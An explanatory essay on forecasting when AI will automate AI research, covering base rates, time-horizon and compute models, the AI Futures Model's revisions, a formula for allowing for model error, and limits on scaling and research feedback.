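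A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, went further and called the method "useless", on the grounds that nobody can say what the first try was or give it a sensible probability. Davidson defends the method by arguing that the comparisons with other projects affect the result much more than the formula does. That answers the complaint about the formula, but the result then depends heavily on which comparisons forecasters choose.

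### Choosing the comparison

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Davidson used four for AGI:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson's 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures. After adjusting for that, Davidson suggested a first-year chance of about 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view.
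- Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If ten would each transform society, and fewer than one in twenty is likely to succeed within a decade, the chance should be below 1/100.
- Inventions that transformed work and society. Counting two in history gives a ceiling of 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had been resolving at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

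Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the last the least informative, although the last had the best data. The base rate from the last class is also out of date, because AI has now solved hundreds of open problems and a base rate is only useful while the conditions that produced it last.

Two readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary of the work, showed how easily the choice of comparison changes the estimate. One noted that the same estimate, 8% by 2036, ought to apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life indefinitely, since they belong to the same classes as AI. Someone who finds that figure absurd for mind reading has to explain why AI is different.

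The other argument is based on numbers of people instead of years. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive keeps doubling, about half of everyone who ever asks the question before AGI arrives will ask it during the last doubling. A person who asks today should therefore expect AGI to arrive soon. This conclusion is much more alarming than Laplace's, but like Laplace's, it uses no information about what AI can do.

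### Why present systems can outweigh the base rate

Davidson's calculation is meant for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI and that AGI doesn't exist. The office knows much more, including that AI writes most of the code merged at Anthropic. Davidson accepts that such a method has little use when people can measure progress towards a goal, as engineers can when forecasting how many transistors will fit on a chip. In 2021 Davidson thought the distance between existing systems and AGI was a reason to go below the method's figures for the next few years, but today's systems are a reason to go above them.

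The office starts from Laplace's 2.7%, or odds of 2 to 71, and how far its estimate should rise depends on another likelihood ratio. If AI as capable as today's would exist in 90% of the cases where the office's event is less than two years away, and in only 10% of the other cases, the ratio is 9. The odds then become 18 to 71, and the estimate rises to 20%. The office used this as its starting estimate when it judged the adviser.

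The finance director should challenge the invented 10%, which is the chance that AI like today's would exist if the event is further off. AI might write most of a company's code for ten years before it could decide what research to do. If the chance is 30% instead, the ratio is only 3 and the estimate rises to just 8%. An argument about what current systems still can't do could therefore bring the office's estimate well below 20%, which no list of failed predictions from the 1960s could do.

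The adviser can see the same systems as the office. By going from 20% to 33%, the office assumes that the adviser also knows something the office couldn't see for itself. It would go back to 20% if that assumption turned out to be wrong.

### Coffee and other scares

People also use false alarms to argue that AI will be safe when it does arrive. In 2024 Alexander discussed what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, after reading an online thread about old fears of coffee. The argument is that people were once wrong to think coffee was dangerous, so people who think AI is dangerous are wrong too.

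Alexander looked for a version of this argument that works. The coffee story shows that warnings can be wrong, which refutes only someone who claims to be certain. It may be meant to remind readers of many other needless panics, but people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and nobody has counted which mistake is more common. If the story is instead meant as one small piece of evidence among many, it matters how the writer found it, because anyone who looks for a needless panic will find one.

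He admits that his own side does something similar. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This story is no better evidence that superintelligent AI is possible than the coffee example is that AI is safe.

The sceptics' best reply is to stop relying on single examples and ask what distinguishes true warnings from false ones. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety*, Malcolm and Simone Collins try this with features such as whether a culture is prone to apocalyptic thinking and whether those giving the warning propose practical solutions. This approach is better, provided that people choose the features before checking which warnings came true. But some of these features describe the audience more than the danger, and people who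 enjoy apocalyptic stories will believe a true warning as readily as a false one.

In *The doomers were right*, algon33 argues that many of the old warnings people now laugh at as false alarms came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, even though later generations were richer. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them before the French Revolution.

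Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent years fixing the problem, and little went wrong. If the office prepares well and avoids serious damage, someone will probably call its adviser's warning a false alarm too.

### The opposite mistake

Enthusiasts can make the same error in reverse. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, but this doesn't show that the next forecast of rapid progress is probably right. A forecast can be too low without any particular higher one being correct. For example, forecasters predicted that AI would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, and it scored 50.3%. A prediction of 90% would have missed by slightly more.

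Real forecasts are just as far apart. The philosopher Toby Ord contrasts Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, with Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The office may conclude from rapid progress since then that 2045 is too late, but it could still expect the AI in 2032 or 2038.

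A run of underestimates can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Ten independent underestimates, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the office's estimate from 20% to 94%. If all ten came from the same unexpected success of language models, they would count as one and raise the estimate only to 27%.

An enthusiast who has predicted human-level AI "within two years" every year since 2015 will eventually be right, but the predictions don't help anyone judge in which years it is actually close. The office should ask both enthusiasts and sceptics for past cases in which they predicted the opposite of what they usually predict, and check whether those predictions were correct.

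## Allowing for the chance that a forecasting model is wrong

In this invented example, the adviser's 80% comes from a model that extends present trends until AI can do a researcher's work. The adviser ran the model many times with different inputs, and AI reached that point by the end of 2028 in 80% of the runs. This method allows for doubt about the inputs but not about the model. If the model leaves out something important, or its code contains a mistake, every run has the same fault. Real models of AI progress have had poorly chosen inputs, omissions and bugs, and correcting them has moved their forecast dates by five years or more.

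### Extending the time horizon

The simplest model extends METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate. It needs the horizon today (H₀), the time the horizon takes to double (D), and the horizon at which AI could take over the job in question (H*). The formula is:

wait = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. In May 2026, METR estimated that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours. Kokotajlo estimates that automating a leading company's coding requires a horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach one year after 37 months, in June 2029.

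Only the 3.1 hours is a measurement. Until early 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the horizon needed at three years. The estimated doubling time depends on which period a forecaster uses. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. The table applies these doubling times to the 80% horizon.

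| Doubling time | Date if AI needs a one-year horizon | Date if AI needs a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 135 days | October 2029 | May 2030 |
| 185 days | January 2031 | November 2031 |
| 210 days | September 2031 | August 2032 |

The dates span more than three years, although they all start from the same measurement. They also assume that the doubling time stays constant. Some forecasters instead expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length would have no finite horizon. If doublings started at four months and each took 10% less time than the last, the 9.3 doublings would take 25 months instead of 37, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. Kokotajlo reports in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that assuming a constant doubling time, with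 his other inputs unchanged, delayed his model's date for automated coding by five years, to 2034.

A long horizon on test tasks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a constant gap of that size would delay automation by about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

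### How one input undid Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) used computing power instead of the length of tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how the method worked and where it failed. Cotra's calculation had four steps:

1. Guess how many operations it would take to train human-level AI. Cotra averaged five kinds of guess, or "anchors". One used the computing capacity of the human brain, and another used all the calculation done by animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations.
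2. Compare this with the most advanced AI of the day, GPT-3, which had taken about 10²³ operations to train.
3. Estimate how fast the computing power available for training will grow, from companies' spending and the price of chips.
4. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed. Combining this with step 3 gives the growth in "effective compute", and therefore the date when it will be enough.

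Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data on what had happened. Both forecasters had been close on spending and the price of computing power. Their figure for total computing power was somewhat too low because they had ignored the growing length of training runs, but their large error was in algorithms.

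| Growth each year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time for effective compute to grow a trillionfold | 22 years | 12 years |

The last row is a simplified calculation. The gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI was a factor of about a trillion (10¹²), so the wait in years is 12 / log₁₀(annual growth). Correcting only the figure for computing power shortens the wait from 22 years to 18, while correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens it to 13. When Crox put all of Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

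Cotra's estimate of 30% algorithmic progress a year came mainly from a study of image recognition. The computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered the figure because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, but not for human-level AI, which nobody has trained. The reason was sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

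Many critics attacked the anchors, especially the one about evolution, but the anchors turned out to matter little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem by pointing out that such a complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported inputs. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs like this one instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the date of today's median forecast.

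### The AI Futures Model

Biological Anchors treated algorithmic progress as something that happens at a steady rate. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, tries to calculate it, including the effect of AI on its own development. In outline, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Project the leading company's computing power and the size of its research staff.
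2. Combine computing power with the efficiency of the software to get effective compute.
3. Convert effective compute into two abilities: coding and "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
4. Work out how much AI with those abilities speeds up research on software. The model allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers having to wait for computing power to run experiments.
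5. Feed the better software back into step 2 and repeat.

The model estimates when AI will pass certain milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also replace the company's human researchers, so this milestone is close to the office's event. The group varies some of the model's inputs from run to run. It based some of these on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

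The first version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is programmers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

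But nobody knows the current uplift precisely. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4, which would move the date up to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, which would delay it to April 2030.

### Four revisions in under two years

The table shows the authors' median dates, adjusted for things the model leaves out. AGI again means AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work.

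| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | during 2027 | during 2027 |

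The delay in the forecast in late 2025 came mostly from rebuilding the model. With Lifland's inputs, the new model put a milestone similar to the Automated Coder almost five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from reducing the effect of partly automated research. A bug in the old model had exaggerated this effect, and the model had also unintentionally assumed that further software progress never gets harder. Another year came from including the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model had left out. The AI Futures Project says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. The old model's error bars could not have accounted for the bug, because it was in every run.

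The April 2026 revision was based more on evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues added results from new AI models, whose time horizons were still growing quickly. Greenblatt changed his mind in the same direction. Redwood Research reported that he had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but by April he expected it to be faster.

In August the AI Futures Project said it felt somewhat more confident, partly because Kokotajlo's three methods gave similar dates. An estimate less than three months later was that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Under the group's most aggressive model, the probability of this had been under 4%.

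A forecaster who gives a wide range of dates should expect to revise the median often as evidence comes in. Revisions are more worrying when they keep moving the median to dates that the forecaster recently considered unlikely. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027. In November 2026 he thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would probably arrive during 2027. Together with the 4% miss, this suggests that the group's forecasts gave too little probability to fast progress. It isn't proof, because the superhuman researcher hasn't arrived and the evidence for the November revision is disputed.

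The office couldn't have fixed the forecasts by moving every date in one direction, because the revisions went later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The forecasters themselves had trouble choosing a direction. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown faults in the model, as his instinct to do so had worked well in 2025. Brendan Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The next evidence pointed to faster progress. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had instead kept the model's median date and raised the probability of both very early and very late arrival. That is a better default for a forecaster who suspects a fault but doesn't know whether it makes the date too early or too late.

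### Explaining the miss

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's inputs and its structure. They called their analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion, but they inferred that AI's contribution to software research had begun to rise faster relative to its benchmark scores than before.

The group still needed a new forecast, so it kept only the model's runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But these were extreme runs of a model that had just performed badly, and in most of them AI already has better research taste than the group's simpler calculations assume. If the model was wrong because it leaves something out, all of these runs leave it out too. The date also moved later when the group required the runs to match its estimate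 of only a 1.2 speed-up in May. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that there was a miss this large. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that METR credited AI with too much of Anthropic's faster progress. METR had found that computing power for training models wasn't a large part of the explanation, but hadn't ruled out computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of this computing power when they become more productive. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI.

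Tadepalli also checked how much help from AI the 1.7 would require. To explain a speed-up of about 1.6, AI would have to make each researcher seven times as fast. He calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which he doubts its staff would accept. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to work with the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies the newer AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. This is strong evidence against a sevenfold gain at OpenAI, but the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Anthropic may be different.

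Other readers accepted the direction of the revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that when progress is accelerating, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can produce a very large error in the forecast date.

### A formula for model error

An office that can't identify the fault in a model can still allow for one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed a method for estimates of rare disasters. They point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the event, the full probability is:

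P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". P(X | unsound) is the fallback, the probability someone should assign to X after learning that the argument is unsound.

Ord and colleagues' test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the safety argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a million. The total probability of disaster is then about 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, which is at least 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure. Ord and colleagues call an estimate suspect when the chance that the argument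 behind it is flawed is much larger than the estimate.

The same reasoning applies to the AI Futures Project's 4%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in August the office had given the model a 70% chance of being sound, and would have given a speed-up of 1.7 by November a 30% chance if the model was unsound. The overall probability of that speed-up would have been 0.04 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 11.8%. This is almost three times the model's figure, and about three-quarters of it comes from the case where the model is unsound. The table shows the result with other weights.

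| Trust in the model | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 30% | Fallback of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 11.8% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 7% | 17% | 32% |

More precise modelling would hardly have helped. If the model had given 0.01% instead of 4%, the full probability would still have been 9% with the original weights.

The office can also use these numbers to decide how much to trust the model afterwards. Of the 11.8%, 2.8 points come from cases where the model is sound, so if the speed-up definitely happened, trust should fall from 70% to 2.8 / 11.8, or 24%. If it definitely didn't happen, trust should rise to 76%. An office that found Tadepalli's criticism fairly persuasive might give the speed-up a 60% chance of being real. Its trust in the model would then be 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 76%, or about 45%.

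### Choosing the fallback

The fallback should not depend on the assumption that might be wrong. If the office distrusts time horizons, it shouldn't take its fallback from another model that uses them. It could use a base rate, a forecast from people who rely on different evidence, or the past record of similar models. For example, if events that such models gave less than a 5% chance had happened one time in five, a fallback of about 20% or more would be reasonable. Few models of AI progress have a long enough record for this calculation, so the fallback usually has to be a judgment.

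"Unsound" also covers very different faults. A small bug might make a model give 4% instead of the correct 6%, while leaving out a cause might make the model useless. An office that can tell these cases apart can give each its own fallback and probability.

The office's fallback is 20%, the probability it would give the AI arriving by the end of 2028 without hearing from the adviser. Its working estimate of 33% is equivalent to putting about 22% trust in the adviser's model, because 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.78 is about 33%. The alternative estimates of 52% and 67% correspond to 53% and 78% trust, respectively. The office uses the formula to check whether 22% is a reasonable level of trust, not to discount the 33% further. It would raise its estimate if the model passed some demanding tests.

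### How people can abuse the formula

Someone who can choose both how much to trust a model and the fallback can get almost any answer between the model's figure and their own opinion. The finance director could trust the adviser's model 10%, choose a fallback of 2% and arrive at about 10%. An enthusiast could put just as little trust in a sceptical model, choose a high fallback and get a high number. Both calculations would look rigorous but mostly reflect what each person already thought.

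An event can still happen even if the forecast of it is unsound. People often overlook this and in effect use a fallback probability of zero. Astral Codex Ten calls a version of this mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people carry on as if nothing unusual will happen because nobody can be sure that the model is right. Biological Anchors shows why this is wrong, since its critics were right that it could fail, but it failed by putting AGI too late.

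People can also use the formula to make any far-fetched danger look serious. If every safety argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and we always assume a 50% chance of disaster when it is, every imaginable disaster gets a probability of at least 0.5%. The mistake is assuming 50%, because most machines don't destroy the world, and finding an error in a proof that one is safe doesn't make it as likely as not that it will.

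To limit these abuses, the office writes down its trust in a model and its fallback, with a reason for each, before it sees the model's result. It follows the same procedure whether it likes or dislikes the forecast. It reports the model's figure, the trust and the fallback separately, so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it.

### Checking a model before relying on it

Trust in a model should come from tests such as hindcasts. In a hindcast, the builder runs the model from a past date, using only information available then, and compares the result with what happened. The adviser could run the model from January 2025 and compare its forecasts of time horizons, revenue and research speed in late 2026 with the actual figures. A failure would be strong evidence against the model, but a pass would be weaker evidence for it, because the adviser knows what happened and may have chosen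 inputs that fit.

Forecasts published in advance avoid that problem, but the result can depend on how people score them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and a later update raised this to about 75%. Weighting predictions equally, instead of categories, would have made the February average 75%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The office cares most about research speed, so it should have given the 17% more attention than the average. But that measure was also unstable, and by November the AI Futures Project's estimate of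 the speed-up from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario.

The adviser should also change one assumption at a time and report how far the date moves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model and treats the ability to tell whether a better test score reflects a real improvement as one part of research taste. If AI gets better at this as fast as it does at other research judgments, the forecast date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is June 2027. At one-sixth of that rate, it is February 2029. An office that knew this would spend its research budget on measuring that ability before refining anything else. Changing one assumption at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination, so the adviser should also vary the most important assumptions together.

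Rival models are most useful when they rely on different evidence. For example, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold a year, to reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. This calculation doesn't depend on time horizons, though the group concedes that there is something silly about it, since fast-growing industries have always levelled off. The agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods in August was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had chosen the inputs for all three and they shared the rest of the model. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though it had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

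Outside reviewers can question assumptions that the builders no longer notice. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal examined the group's 2025 models at length and thought most objections still applied after the group updated its work that June. In July, Lifland moved his median date for AGI two years later, partly because of corrections to the model. But reviewers can't check evidence that is withheld from them. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. Outsiders can check that benchmark scores rose faster but have much less evidence for the factor of 1.7.

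The office can get better access to its own adviser's work. It hires a reviewer to examine the code, the inputs and the hindcast, and to estimate how likely the model is to contain a serious fault. The reviewer must give this estimate before seeing the 80%, so that it can't depend on whether that number seems too high or too low.

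## Estimating how much progress may still lie ahead

The adviser's model stops once AI can do a researcher's work, but AI could keep improving after that. The damage the office fears depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly. Nobody can calculate where progress will end, but the office can work out how fast some of the inputs can grow and how much AI already speeds up its own development.

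### Full marks and human ability

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best AI systems then score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is most capable. Similarly, if every pupil in a class gets full marks on an arithmetic test, the teacher still doesn't know who could manage algebra.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model moves up the index by doing well on harder benchmarks, so scores can keep rising after the easier ones saturate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above what an earlier trend would have predicted. But testers still need a supply of hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the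 abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A perfect benchmark score doesn't prove that AI can do a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI some of Epoch AI's everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models scored 65% on average. A saturated benchmark can therefore make AI look more capable than it is, and it doesn't help predict what AI will do later.

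AI can surpass human ability. Chess programs beat the world champion in 1997 and kept improving until no human could compete with them. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn within one lifetime. AI developers can use far more power, copy a trained model thousands of times and run it faster than a person thinks. Human ability may still slow AI progress in subjects where models learn mainly by imitating people, or where people have to judge the answers. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof, so models can practise on problems that nobody has solved.

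### Limits on the pace and on the final level

A law of physics could rule out an advance in AI for good, but most of the limits that people discuss would only delay it. A shortage of chips, for example, lasts until someone makes more.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity keeps growing at that rate, it will be almost 100 times as large in five years. A shortage of electric power may prevent that. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues judged that power would be the tightest limit on the largest training run of 2030, but would still allow about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The estimate is more than two years old, so the office treats it as a rough guide.

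Developers may also run short of text to train on. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of useful public text written by humans, and expects models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in programming. A data shortage would therefore slow progress most in subjects where answers can't be checked quickly, such as management or diplomacy.

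Money has grown faster than the other inputs. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July. If it grew eightfold every year, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, in late 2029. Revenue growth therefore has to slow within about three years unless the whole economy starts growing extremely fast, though slower growth would still leave the companies with enormous budgets.

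Physics sets a more distant limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 15 years. Nobody has a comparable estimate for software, because nobody knows the minimum computing power a given ability requires. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows only that human-level ability is possible with very little energy.

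| Limit | What it mainly bounds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Pace | New capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year |
| Power | Pace | A training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 |
| Data | Pace, and perhaps the final level in subjects without quick checks | Models use all public human text between 2026 and 2032 |
| Money | Pace | Eightfold annual revenue growth can last about three more years |
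| Experiments | Pace | None that specialists agree on |
| Physics | Final level | Conventional chips at most about 200 times as efficient as in 2023 |

### How research feedback works

Research feedback occurs when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AI already writes code, runs experiments and, in some projects, tests its own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI says progress could either speed up or slow down as AI takes over more of this work.

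A simple model shows what decides between the two. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of computing power stays fixed. Software efficiency (S) is the amount of useful AI work that each unit of computing power produces. It grows with all the research effort so far (E), and the rate of new effort is proportional to S, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more research:

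S = Eʳ (in suitable units), and rate of new effort ∝ S

The exponent r measures how well research pays off, and has nothing to do with the correlation r used for forecasters who share evidence. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. By then the AI also works twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

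2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but AI working twice as fast finishes it in 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take only about 20 months in total. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so some limit would stop the process before then. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort and twice as long as the last, so the first three take 6, 12 and 24 months.

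The table starts with a six-month doubling in each case.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency after one year | Efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 times today's | 11 times today's |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 3.6 times | 70 times |
| 1 | The same | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.4 times | Reaches a limit before then |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 5.8 times | Reaches a limit before then |

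After one year, the model's highest result is only about twice its lowest. After five years, its results range from 11 times today's efficiency to the upper limit, which is unknown.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that r is probably above 1 for AI software, which would let progress accelerate even with fixed computing power. A later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), uses values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

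These estimates depend on measurements that have been badly wrong before. If efficiency and total research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithm of efficiency's annual growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's. Suppose effort grows by 50% a year. If efficiency triples every year, as in the later estimate of algorithmic progress, r is ln 3 / ln 1.5, or 2.7. If efficiency grows by 30% a year, as in Cotra's Biological Anchors model, r is only 0.65. The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress accelerates.

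Forethought also used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Those researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, which may account for some of the progress credited to them. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while computing power stays fixed, each extra researcher may achieve less. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that doubling labour alone raises effort by a factor of only 1.41. The length of each doubling then changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1/2). With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last, rather than 11% less time as in the first version of the model. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. That may be too pessimistic, because better software also makes experiments need less computing power. Forethought lists fixed computing power first among the obstacles it considers.

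The value of r could also fall as researchers use up the best ideas. An average over past decades can't show when that will happen.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The model describes a future in which AI does all the research. The most direct evidence about the present comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI, and received Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they didn't have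 unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

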